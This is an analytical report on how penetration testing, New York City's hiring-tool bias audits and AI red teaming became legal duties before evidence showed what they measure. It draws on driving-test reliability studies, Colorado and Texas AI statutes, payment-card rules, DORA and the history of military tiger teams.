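# How testing practices become legal requirements before anyone has shown what they measure

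## What a test can show and what a law needs from it

A required test is one that a binding rule obliges someone to carry out or pass. Driving tests and vehicle crash tests are old examples. Legislators and regulators have since extended such requirements to computer systems, and three practices that began as customs among experts are now legal duties for some organisations. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. A bias audit, under New York City's hiring law, is a yearly independent calculation of how different groups fare when an automated tool screens them for jobs or promotion. Red teaming, as AI developers use the term, is a deliberate attempt to make a model or system behave in unwanted ways.

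Codification makes such a practice binding, through a statute, a regulation, a standard to which a law refers, or a contract that someone enforces. In all three cases, codification came before good evidence that the test measures what matters for the law's purpose. That order is not obviously a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. To judge whether a legislature chose well, we need to know what conclusions a test result can support. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have argued about that for a century, and most of their vocabulary applies here too.

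### Reliability and validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a test result. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes a plainer definition from 1927, "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure". The American professional bodies for education research, psychology and educational measurement have since adopted a definition that requires evidence to support a particular reading of the scores for a particular purpose (Shepard, 2016), so "a valid test" is shorthand for a claim about both.

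*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that predicts how long an applicant will stay in a job. An employer takes a low score as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. The forecast may be accurate, but people also leave because of working conditions or better offers elsewhere, so an accurate forecast is not evidence of how diligent an applicant is.

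From here on, this report mostly uses three narrower terms. Reliability is whether a test gives the same result when it is repeated or run by a different tester. Construct validity is whether the test measures the property its users think it measures, such as safety or bias. Predictive validity is whether the results forecast what later happens in use.

The British practical driving test illustrates all of them. A candidate fails by making one serious or dangerous fault, or more than 15 lesser ones. *Driving Tests* (Baughan and Sexton, 2001) reports a reliability study in which 366 learners took the test twice within a few days. Neither the learner nor the second examiner knew the first result. Only 64% of the learners got the same result both times, and of the 137 who passed the first test, 57 failed the second. With the same pass rates, about 52% would have got matching results by chance.

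Results more likely vary because learners book a test when they are only just good enough. The examiners are probably not the cause, since two examiners in the same car nearly always agree. In Baughan and Sexton's simplified model, a driver who averages one serious fault per test gets the same result twice only 53% of the time, because luck decides whether the fault turns up on the day. A driver who averages four gets the same result twice 96% of the time.

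Construct validity is harder to establish. *Equality in the driving test* (Smith, Christmas and colleagues, 2025) reports that men pass the practical test more often than women but have a higher risk of injury collisions once they start driving. Interviews for the study suggested several explanations, including that men are more confident and less bothered by having an examiner beside them, but the available data only partly supported these explanations. If they are right, test results partly reflect composure under observation rather than safe driving.

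To test predictive validity, Baughan and Sexton matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers with the accidents the drivers reported in their first six months. The number of lesser faults on the test had no relation to accidents among men and only a weak one among women. A link appeared once the researchers adjusted for age, mileage and driving in the dark. People with many faults seem to be somewhat less safe, but they also drive less.

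Everyone in that sample had passed, so the study cannot show how many accidents the failed candidates would have had. Most tests used to decide who may proceed have this problem, because the people who fail have no later record to check. Mukundan and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where employers mostly observe the performance of the people they hired.

The evidence is better for the on-road test that New Zealand introduced in 1999 for drivers aged 80 and over. *An analysis of changes in mobility and safety of older drivers* cites a study in which failing the test was associated with more crashes, after adjusting for age and other factors. New Zealand still ended general use of the test in 2006, partly because older drivers do not crash more than others per licence holder. A test's predictive validity does not show that the people required to take it needed testing.

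A test can also be perfectly reliable and still worthless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of defining undesirable AI behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Every tester would agree on every score, but the scores would have nothing to do with safety. Repeating a test more times reduces random variation but does not correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

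Tests of AI models often also have reliability problems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format. If a rule doesn't specify the format, whoever chooses it partly determines the score.

### Finding faults and showing that none remain

A tester who breaks into a network has shown that it has a way in, even if the method was haphazard and the tester was lucky. A tester who tries and fails has shown much less, because the network may be secure or the attempt may have been poor.

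The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *The Programming Task Considered as an Intellectual Challenge* that testing works very well "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was the multiplier in his university's computer, which needed less than 100 microseconds for each multiplication but would have taken more than 30,000 years to try every possible pair of numbers. Any feasible set of trials covers only a tiny fraction of the cases and can miss whole classes of critical ones.

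A clean test result can be evidence that a model rarely fails, though not that it never does. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong this evidence is. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts. Its chance of getting through *n* independent prompts without a failure is 0.99 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at 299 prompts. A clean run of that length is therefore decent evidence that the true rate is under 1%.

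If the harm occurs only once in 100,000 prompts, the same standard of evidence requires about 300,000 prompts. A model with that failure rate would get through AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, without a failure 99.5% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence against that harm. Kaur concludes that current test sets are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur works for a security vendor, but the arithmetic is standard and easy to check. It assumes that the trials are independent, and the result applies to ordinary use only if the test prompts resemble those the model will receive there. When these assumptions fail, a clean result usually shows less than the formula suggests.

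Dijkstra's remedy was to stop treating the machine as a black box, because an engineer who understands its internal structure can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too. Engineers mostly cannot make this argument about present AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

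### The same certificate from a strong test and a weak one

If 100 out of 1,000 systems are unsafe and a test never fails a safe one, the test's results depend only on its catch rate, the share of unsafe systems that it fails.

| | Test catches 90% | Test catches 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe systems that fail | 90 | 20 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 10 | 80 |
| All systems that pass | 910 | 980 |
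| Unsafe share of those that pass | 1.1% | 8.2% |

Without any test, 10% of the systems on the market would be unsafe. The strong test cuts that share to about 1%, while the weak one barely reduces it. Buyers see the same certificate whichever test a system passed.

The number of failures does not show how well a test detects unsafe systems either. If 20 of 1,000 systems fail, a regulator cannot tell from that number whether the test was the weak one in the table or one that catches 90% of unsafe systems. The stronger test would fail 20 systems if 22 were unsafe, leaving 2 dangerous systems among the 980 that passed.

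Showing what a test measures requires validation, which means checking the test against something outside it. A researcher can give the testers systems with known faults and count how many of the faults they find, or follow the systems that passed and record what goes wrong later.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared a test's predictions with a model's behavior after release. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies misbehaved, then made the same count on real traffic after release. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's more traditional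 test, built from prompts that earlier models had handled badly, did so 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Before this comparison, either test's results would have looked respectable in a safety report.

The study also reports its misses. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of one behaviour per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher than predicted. Across all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. AI graders counted the cases both before and after release, so the comparison would not reveal any kind of case they consistently miss. Even so, outsiders can now judge roughly how far to trust the method, which they cannot do for most tests of AI models.

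Saying that a test's validity is not established means only that no study has estimated its catch rate or its link to later harm. This is true of much AI testing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of risk management practices, including red teaming, remains limited.

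These tests can still be useful. Their catch rate is unknown but might be 90%, and the faults that testers find are real whatever the rate. A test can also do good even if it doesn't sort people correctly. Baughan and Sexton argue that the driving test could improve road safety even if its results for actual candidates were pure chance, so long as the prospect of taking it made learners practise and it reliably failed people who were nowhere near ready. Penetration tests presumably have a similar benefit when a company patches its obvious holes the week before the testers arrive. But that benefit comes from the preparation, so it isn't evidence that what the certificate says is true.

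### Four things a law can require

How valid a test needs to be depends on what the law requires. The least demanding rule only requires someone to run a test. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The clause refers to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but names none and sets no pass mark. If the purpose is to find and fix problems, such a duty can be useful even when the test is fairly crude.

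A law can also prescribe the method, as New York City's rules for bias audits do in part. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. (An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group.) A fixed method should make results more reliable from one auditor to the next, but it does not make them more valid. If the prescribed calculation fails to measure what it is meant to measure, every audit will have the same flaw.

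A law may also require test results to be published. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless they post a summary of its latest audit on their website. This leaves job applicants, journalists and rival firms to interpret the results, and they can compare two published numbers only if the auditors measured the same thing.

A law needs the most evidence from a test when it sets a threshold that products must meet, because it then treats every product that meets the threshold as acceptable. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2008) sets such thresholds for the forces and accelerations on dummies in test crashes. There was some evidence for this standard. In the Federal Register (1995), the US government's official journal, the road safety agency described it as "highly effective at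 reducing actual fatality risk". The agency was judging its own rule, and a national push for seat belts was also under way, but the claim is at least about deaths on the road rather than measurements on dummies.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit shows a very low ratio complies once it has had the audit done, posted the summary online and notified candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says the law requires no specific action on the results, though separate laws against discrimination still apply.

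## The routes by which a testing practice enters the law

A legislature can write a test into a statute, but agencies, standards bodies, customers and the parties to a lawsuit can also make one binding. These routes differ in who chooses the wording and who can change it later, but most don't require anyone to show that the test works.

| Route | Who writes the words | Who can change them | Is anyone asked for evidence that the test works? |
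| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A statute names the practice | Legislators, often from someone else's draft | The legislature | Not as a rule, though witnesses may offer it |
| An agency makes a rule | Agency staff | The agency, within the statute's limits | The public can comment, and a court may demand reasons |
| A law refers to an outside standard | The body that publishes the standard | That body, sometimes with no new vote | Depends on the body's own procedures |
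| A law gives testers a defence | Legislators, often with borrowed definitions | The legislature, or whoever controls the definition | The company must prove that it met the terms, not that the test is valid |
| A contract requires the test | Usually the stronger party | The parties | Only if one of them asks |
| A settlement requires the test | Lawyers for the agency and the accused company | The parties, or a court | Rarely, because settling avoids a trial |

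Lawmakers usually hear evidence before they name a practice in a statute, but much of it concerns the harm they want to prevent. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* for the state's 2025 AI act cites witnesses who warned that unchecked AI systems could compromise privacy, perpetuate bias and make erroneous decisions. Such testimony can justify action on AI without showing whether a particular test would help. People outside the legislature may also draft the law. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a working group created by Colorado's governor wrote the proposal for the state's 2026 AI law, and legislators adopted it nearly verbatim.

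A statute can instead leave the method to an agency. New York's city council required bias audits of hiring tools, but a city department chose the impact ratio as the calculation. Agencies usually publish a draft and invite comments, so a sceptical statistician can object to the method. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the attorney general to take written comments on any rules, hold at least one public hearing and involve consumer advocates, developers, companies that use the systems, and sector regulators. Measurement specialists are not on that list, but they are not barred from taking part.

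Legislators can also write a law that refers to a document someone else maintains. Colorado's earlier AI act, from 2024, referred to the "latest version" of a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST could therefore change what Colorado companies had to do by revising its framework, without any vote in the state legislature. In the EU, a product that follows an officially cited standard can be legally presumed to comply.

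A contract can make a test mandatory without any public process. The payment card industry imposed penetration tests on merchants this way, and a government can do the same as a customer. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that procurement rules can turn voluntary expectations into a condition of selling to the state. On its five-point scale of legal force, a policy that binds only government suppliers gets a 3. That seems fair for the policy's formal reach, but a supplier with one big public customer may have no real choice but to comply.

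Settlements are the least visible route. The US Federal Trade Commission polices careless data security under a ban on unfair and deceptive practices that mentions neither security nor testing. Most of the companies it accuses settle, and each settlement binds only the company that signs it. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2014) argue that lawyers still study the settlements much as they study court rulings, to learn what the Commission considers reasonable.

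In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the Federal Trade Commission's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security programme without making clear what that meant. The Commission has since written more specific orders, which commonly require yearly penetration tests. The court wanted an order that a judge could enforce, and a required test meets that need whether or not it measures security well.

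### Colorado's defence for companies that test

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or similar opportunities. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also created an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability even if the accusation is true.

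To use the defence, a company had to discover a violation through user feedback, an internal review, or "adversarial testing or red teaming" as NIST defines or uses those terms, and then cure it. The company also had to otherwise comply with NIST's framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with an accepted equivalent. The company had the burden of proof, and it could use the defence only against the attorney general.

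That clause combined several routes. Legislators wrote it, NIST controlled the definition of red teaming, outside bodies supplied the management standards, and the attorney general could write further rules on how the defence would work.

Under this clause, a company had a defence only if someone had found a violation and fixed it, so a clean red-team report was not enough. That is stricter than the account by Andrew Eichen, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, who describes the act as letting companies comply by showing that they had done adversarial testing.

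This is a sensible way to use a test of unknown validity, because the legislature could reward the repair of a real fault without knowing what share of faults the test catches. The clause also gave companies some reason to want a thorough test, since they could not use this defence for a violation their testers missed. The other condition is weaker in this respect, because compliance with a management framework is easier to document than the absence of discrimination and reveals less about what the system does.

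Little of this survives. Legislators postponed the act's effective date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What's Ahead* (2025). In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to challenge the act. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the attorney general also promised not to enforce the act over the summer.

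In May the legislature passed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces that whole part of the legal code. The new text does not mention red teaming and provides no affirmative defence. Companies must tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain decisions that go against them, and let them correct wrong data or ask for human review. Until 2030, a company that receives a notice of violation will usually have 60 days to fix the problem. The change takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 wording formally remains in the code until then.

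*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists what the legislature removed, including the duty of care, mandatory impact assessments and risk management programmes. It describes xAI's claims as constitutional claims about free speech and equal protection. Neither depends on whether red teaming detects discrimination. The legislature seems to have removed the testing clause because it removed the duty that the clause softened.

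Texas still has a similar clause, in force since January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bars courts from holding a company liable if the company discovers a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Unlike Colorado's clause, it does not say that the company must also cure the violation. Another section bars the attorney general from suing if a company fixes the problem and documents the fix within 60 days of a notice, so the testing defence matters mostly to companies that have failed to do that. Read literally, the defence would protect a company whose managers ignored a violation its red team had found, though a court might well refuse to read it that way.

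### Why legislators choose a test they cannot vouch for

Officials can check whether a company ran a test by a deadline much more easily than they can check whether its product is safe. LabMD's case shows how much this difference matters when lawyers dispute an order. It also matters in politics, because a legislator can cite a testing requirement as something definite that a bill does.

A testing duty also lets the legislature avoid deciding how much harm is too much. Eichen defends this on technical grounds, arguing that a general numerical limit is hard to write because a generative AI system's output depends heavily on context and on small changes in the prompt. Governments can instead list the outcomes that worry them and require independent testers to look for those. This is a reasonable argument for red teaming as a search method, but somebody still has to decide which results are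 acceptable. If the law doesn't set that standard, the company that ordered the test probably will.

A testing practice enters the law more easily when people are already available to do the work. AI red teaming grew out of cybersecurity, where firms were selling simulated attacks long before chatbots existed. A legislature can set an early start date when it requires an existing service, whereas a new kind of measurement may still have to be invented.

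Acting quickly matters most after a scandal. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about a month after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to misstating billions of dollars in expenses. The act required managers to assess their company's financial controls each year and outside auditors to report on that assessment. There were already accounting firms to do this work. Legislatures can also move quickly without a scandal. Colorado's first AI act took 37 days from introduction to signature, based on the dates in FastDemocracy's legislative tracker, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its replacement took 13 days, although the working group had spent months on the draft.

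Researchers who score AI policies have recently added a small incentive to require testing. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) rates bills on several indices, including one for safety and security. Mandatory testing before release, such as red teaming, carries 25% of the weight in that index, more than any other item, while third-party audits carry 10%. The weights partly reflect what existing policies emphasise, so a practice can score well because many legislators have already chosen it. The researchers state that they measure emphasis, not effectiveness.

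Prabhakar and colleagues score national policies from 1 to 5 on many items. On the red teaming item, a country gets a 1 if its policy does not mention red teaming and a 5 if it sets comprehensive requirements with specific methods and scenarios. The score does not depend on whether the methods work, so a detailed requirement to use a poor test would score higher than a cautious one that left the method open. The item makes up only 1% of the total under the default weights. Prabhakar and colleagues also warn that they have not established the reliability or validity of their scoring.

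A third scheme, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), instead credits a country when its institutions have published red-team results for specific models or when official guidance exists. Published results at least give outsiders something to examine. All three schemes are too new for anyone to know whether their scores drive legislation.

### Power's rituals and Edelman's borrowed compliance

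The accounting scholar Michael Power offers one older theory of why checks spread without proof that they work. In *The Audit Society* (1999), he describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment. He attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control.

In Power's account, auditors often cannot directly observe what the public cares about, such as whether a hospital treats patients well. They check the organisation's records and internal controls instead, and the organisation reshapes its work to produce records they can check. The audit is a ritual in that performing it properly reassures people, whatever it detects. When a scandal follows, critics blame the particular auditors and ask for more auditing, so the practice survives. *Reforming auditing and risk management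 to improve governance*, a summary of this research by Power's university, LSE, adds a later argument, prompted by the financial crisis, that risks which were easy to audit had received more attention than complex ones.

If reassurance were the main purpose, we would expect laws that require a test but attach no consequence to its result. New York's hiring law seems close to this because it sets no minimum impact ratio, though publishing the results might still shame some employers into changing their tools.

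Colorado's 2024 defence fits Power's account poorly because a reassuring result was useless to the company. The 2026 repeal also fits it poorly, because legislators responded to the dispute by dropping the test instead of asking for a better one.

The larger difficulty is that good tests reassure people too. Crash tests reassure car buyers, and there is some evidence that they also save lives, so we can't infer from the reassurance whether a test does anything else. Maltby opens *There is no such thing as audit society* by acknowledging the extraordinary success of Power's ideas among academics and journalists. That success shows that many people recognised what Power described, but it is much weaker evidence that his explanation is right.

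The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a more specific process, which she called legal endogeneity, in which the organisations a law is supposed to govern help to determine what it means. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers responded with written policies, complaint procedures and training. As these spread, people came to expect them of any law-abiding employer. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law.

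*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges became more likely over time to infer fair treatment from the mere existence of such procedures. In 1998 the Supreme Court made part of this explicit by giving employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures on offer. The sample covers only disputes that reached a written opinion, and it cannot show how much discrimination the procedures missed, but it is still firmer support than Power's thesis has.

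Colorado's red-teaming clause also grew out of company practice. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of outside red teamers to the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. It adds that NIST's guidelines, commissioned by a 2023 US executive order, were to draw partly on methods developed by laboratories like OpenAI. The order of events is clear enough, though OpenAI has an interest in presenting its own practice as the model. In 2024 Colorado gave legal credit for red teaming as NIST defined or used the term, so a company practice had reached a state statute in about two years. The judges Edelman studied took decades, and they mostly inferred compliance without a legislature telling them to.

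Later events fit the theory less well. Part of the industry attacked the underlying duty instead of settling for recognition of its own practices, and it largely succeeded. The new law also provides that complying with it "is not a defense" to breaking any other law, which Edelman might have welcomed. Texas kept its red-teaming clause. Edelman's theory is probably better than Power's at explaining where legislators found the words, but two states are too few to settle much.

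### Acting before the evidence is in

Carvão and colleagues connect the timing problem to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book. Early in a technology's life, governments can still steer it but do not know its future effects. By the time they know, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. The usual conclusion is that governments should sometimes act on weak evidence.

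The same dilemma applies to the test, though. A legislature can change a testing duty most easily in the duty's first years, before companies have built their procedures around it, but that is also when the legislature knows least about whether the test works. Carvão and colleagues warn that prescriptive rules can freeze early assumptions into law. The route affects how serious this problem is. An agency can normally correct a formula without having the legislature reopen the act, while changing a method written into a statute requires a new vote. Colorado's legislators held that vote quickly, but only after a lawsuit and two years of political trouble.

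An early test can also do harm if people trust it too much. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, the weak test cut the unsafe share of systems on the market only from 10% to 8.2%. If the certificate then leads people to use these systems a quarter more than before, and the extra use is spread evenly, total use of unsafe systems will be higher than it would have been without the test. With a test that catches 90% of unsafe systems, use would have to grow about ninefold before that happened. A legislature that doesn't know the catch rate can't tell how much extra use would cancel out the test's benefit.

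Delaying a testing requirement also harms people if the technology is already in use, and even a crude test will find some faults that companies can fix. Supporters of early requirements can also argue that evidence about a test rarely appears while the test is optional, because few companies run it, those that do use different methods, and they have little reason to publish embarrassing results. A requirement gives testers steady work and can produce enough results for researchers to compare with later harm. The British study of new drivers' accidents was possible because the driving test is compulsory.

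This seems to me the best argument for acting early, but it holds only if the law requires someone to keep comparable records and find out what happened afterwards.

 

The Texas act creates a programme in which companies can try out AI systems for up to 36 months with some rules suspended. Participants must send the state quarterly reports on performance, risks and consumer feedback, and a state department must send the legislature an annual report with recommendations for changing the law. The act's red-teaming defence has no comparable reporting duty, so a company can find a violation through red teaming and rely on the defence without giving the state any evidence of how often red teams miss violations.

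## Penetration testing: from expert practice to yearly duty

Penetration testing has been required for longer than bias audits or AI red teaming, so researchers have had more time to find out what it achieves. Card companies began requiring merchants to do it in 2004, when the US military had already known about it for more than thirty years.

### How a test runs

Before the attack starts, the client and the testers agree on the scope (which systems are targets) and on rules of engagement, such as the permitted hours and what happens to any customer data the testers reach. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for companies that handle card payments, also advises them to agree on when the test ends. It might end when the testers see restricted data, take over a device that administrators use, or fail to compromise any target.

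Reconnaissance comes next. In a black-box test, the client tells the testers nothing, so they first have to find the systems. In a white-box test, the client may give them network diagrams, lists of expected services, and other documentation. The Council sees little value in black-box tests of card systems because the testers spend time and money discovering what the client could have told them.

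The testers then try to exploit the weaknesses they found. They might get in through an outdated web server, find an administrator's password there and use it to open the customer database. A vulnerability scan, a mostly automated search for known flaws, would probably list the outdated server but would not show that an attacker could reach the database through it. Scanning a machine takes seconds or minutes, while a penetration test can last days or weeks.

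Afterwards the testers describe each weakness in a report, the client fixes what it can, and the testers repeat the attacks that worked.

The company being tested makes many of the choices that determine how hard the test is. It defines which systems are critical, and it can have the testers attack a copy instead of the live system. The Council does not require testers to try to trick the staff or to hold a particular certificate. It also lets the company use its own employees as testers if they are organisationally separate from the managers of the target systems. Two companies can therefore run very different tests and both comply.

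### The tiger teams

In the late 1960s the US military wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), by a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, recommended that experts inspect and test such a computer before it handled classified information. It also recommended that outsiders do some of the testing and that some attempts to penetrate sensitive systems be unannounced. The task force warned that certifying a system was "not a fully developed technique".

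The groups that attempted these break-ins were called tiger teams. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, doubted their value as a test because the results depended so heavily on who was in the team. Fixing the flaws that a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team failed to break in, the system's security was still "unknown". No team was known to have failed at that point, so the meaning of such a failure was still a theoretical question.

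Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then broke into Multics, a shared computer system that they considered significantly better designed for security than its contemporaries. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) repeated Anderson's warning about tiger teams.

They also planted a hidden way in, called a trap door, on the development system at MIT to see whether anyone would notice. The manufacturer, Honeywell, shipped it to a computer in the Pentagon. Although the published report contained a hint, nobody found the trap door until about a year later, when it produced an odd error during an intensive security audit at General Motors. One planted fault is far too few to estimate a catch rate, but this is a rare case in which somebody knew of a fault while others were checking the system.

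Karger and Schell (2002) returned to the subject in a commentary, *Thirty Years Later*. They call authorised hacking "utterly useless" for finding malicious code that only a secret key will activate, but accept in a footnote that penetration tests can identify some kinds of weakness for repair. One of them was working in an ethical hacking laboratory at IBM at the time.

These reports are not independent of each other. Anderson sat on the Defense Science Board's technical panel, and Schell managed the Air Force programme that paid for Anderson's study. But their argument, which Dijkstra also made about software bugs, doesn't depend on who makes it.

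The Multics break-in was still useful. Honeywell had turned down an Air Force proposal to improve the system's security, saying it was already secure enough. Karger and Schell attacked the system to show that it was not, and Honeywell later built the improvements into the standard product. The Air Force only needed to show that holes existed, which penetration tests are well suited to do.

Specialists at the time expected something better to replace penetration testing. Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974), in *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, a RAND paper, described the existing techniques as "quite primitive" and based mainly on penetration testing. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, treated penetration testing as a cost-effective tool to use until new designs arrived, such as the security kernel, a core of code that controls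 all access to data and is small enough for engineers to prove correct. The Air Force ordered an end to its own work on such a kernel in August 1976. Others later built working kernels, but by 2002, according to Karger and Schell, the big vendors had largely ignored them (Schell's company had a commercial interest in one). Penetration testing, which was meant to be temporary, is still used in their place.

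### From card contracts to financial law

Visa published the first version of the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* in December 2004. Legislators and regulators have since written similar requirements into law, mostly for finance.

| Rule | Date | Who must test | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment card standard | December 2004 | Merchants and others that handle card data | Test at least once a year and after any significant change |
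| New York's financial cybersecurity rule | March 2017, amended November 2023 | Banks, insurers and others that the state's financial regulator licenses | Test once a year; until the amendment took effect, effective continuous monitoring was an alternative |
| US Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule | Amended December 2021, testing duty from June 2023 | Mortgage brokers, car dealers that arrange loans, and other non-bank financial firms | Test once a year, unless the firm has effective continuous monitoring |
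| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Applies from January 2025 | Financial firms | Test systems behind critical functions yearly, by a suitable method; selected firms also undergo a threat-led test at least every three years |
| US health-data security proposal | January 2025, not adopted | Hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Test at least once every 12 months |

The card industry required yearly penetration tests before it explained how to do them. In 2007 a member of a security mailing list still thought a company might never need a penetration test, and Wright (2007) replied in *FW: PCI DSS* by quoting the requirement to test "at least once a year".

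The first official guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Requirement 11.3 Penetration Testing* (2008), was four pages long. It recommended that companies document the method and the results but set no reporting requirements. If the testers got in, the company was to fix the weakness and repeat the test until it was "clean". A clean retest is a reasonable check on the repair, but Anderson had said that a clean test leaves the security of the whole system unknown.

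The detailed guidance came out in March 2015, more than ten years after testing became a duty. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Council Publishes Guidance on Penetration Testing* (2015), released the same day, cited a report by the telecoms company Verizon which found that security testing was the only area of the standard in which compliance fell over the past year. Compliance measures whether companies did the required testing, so this finding doesn't show whether the ones that did suffered fewer thefts.

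The current version, which Security Arsenal's *PCI DSS penetration testing requirements (Requirement 11.4)* summarises for customers, is more demanding. Testers must attack from both outside and inside the network, follow a defined method, and test again after repairs. Companies that isolate their card systems from the rest of the network must also test that isolation, every 12 months for merchants and every six for service providers.

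The standard binds businesses by contract, but Nevada made it law in 2009 by requiring businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version. The card industry can so change what Nevada law requires by issuing a new version, much as NIST could under Colorado's first AI act.

When the Federal Trade Commission proposed changes to its own rule in 2019, it said it had based them largely on New York's 2017 rule, and the final testing clause is nearly a copy. Both rules originally let a firm skip the yearly test if it had effective continuous monitoring, meaning systems that detect changes that may create vulnerabilities. New York dropped that alternative in its 2023 amendment, but the Commission kept it. No published comparison settles whether monitoring can replace a penetration test.

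DORA's threat-led test is much more ambitious than an ordinary penetration test. Specialists first study which criminals or states are likely to attack the firm and how they work. A red team then uses those attackers' methods against the firm's live systems, while only a small group inside the firm knows about the exercise. Afterwards, the red team and the firm's defenders review the attacks together. The technical standard for these tests, which the European Commission adopted in February 2025, requires at least 12 weeks of active attack and sets minimum experience for outside testers, including five years for the team's manager.

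After the test, the authority issues an attestation that the firm carried it out according to the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the test. The attestation rightly does not certify that the firm is secure. Longer tests with more experienced attackers probably find more weaknesses, but the standard specifies the effort that goes into a test and does not require anyone to measure what share of the weaknesses it finds.

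The US health department's proposal has stalled. The final rule is no longer on the department's regulatory agenda and will not come before July 2027, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) by the EHR Association, a trade group of health-record software companies. The group objected to other clauses, which would require encryption and passwords to match "prevailing" or "current" recommendations without naming any. A company can more easily tell whether it has tested within the last 12 months than whether its encryption follows a standard the rule doesn't name.

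### Where the yearly interval came from

The Defense Science Board's task force explicitly declined to recommend how often to repeat its tests. It wanted the officials responsible for each system to decide, and it expected the interval to change as they gained confidence in the system. They were also to repeat some tests after every malfunction and every hardware or software change.

The payment card standard kept the requirement to test after a significant change and added a yearly test. The 2008 and 2015 guidance don't explain why the test should be yearly. They also don't define a "significant" change, because that depends on the company's systems. An assessor can therefore check the yearly test by its date, but has to argue about whether a change was significant enough to require the other test.

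The yearly interval may have come from auditors' habits. Companies already had yearly accounts and audits, and a 2002 US law required federal agencies to test their security controls at least annually. A penetration test also takes days or weeks of skilled work, so monthly tests would have been expensive. This explanation is a plausible guess. None of the rules in the table is based on a published study showing that testing every 12 months is better than testing every six or 24.

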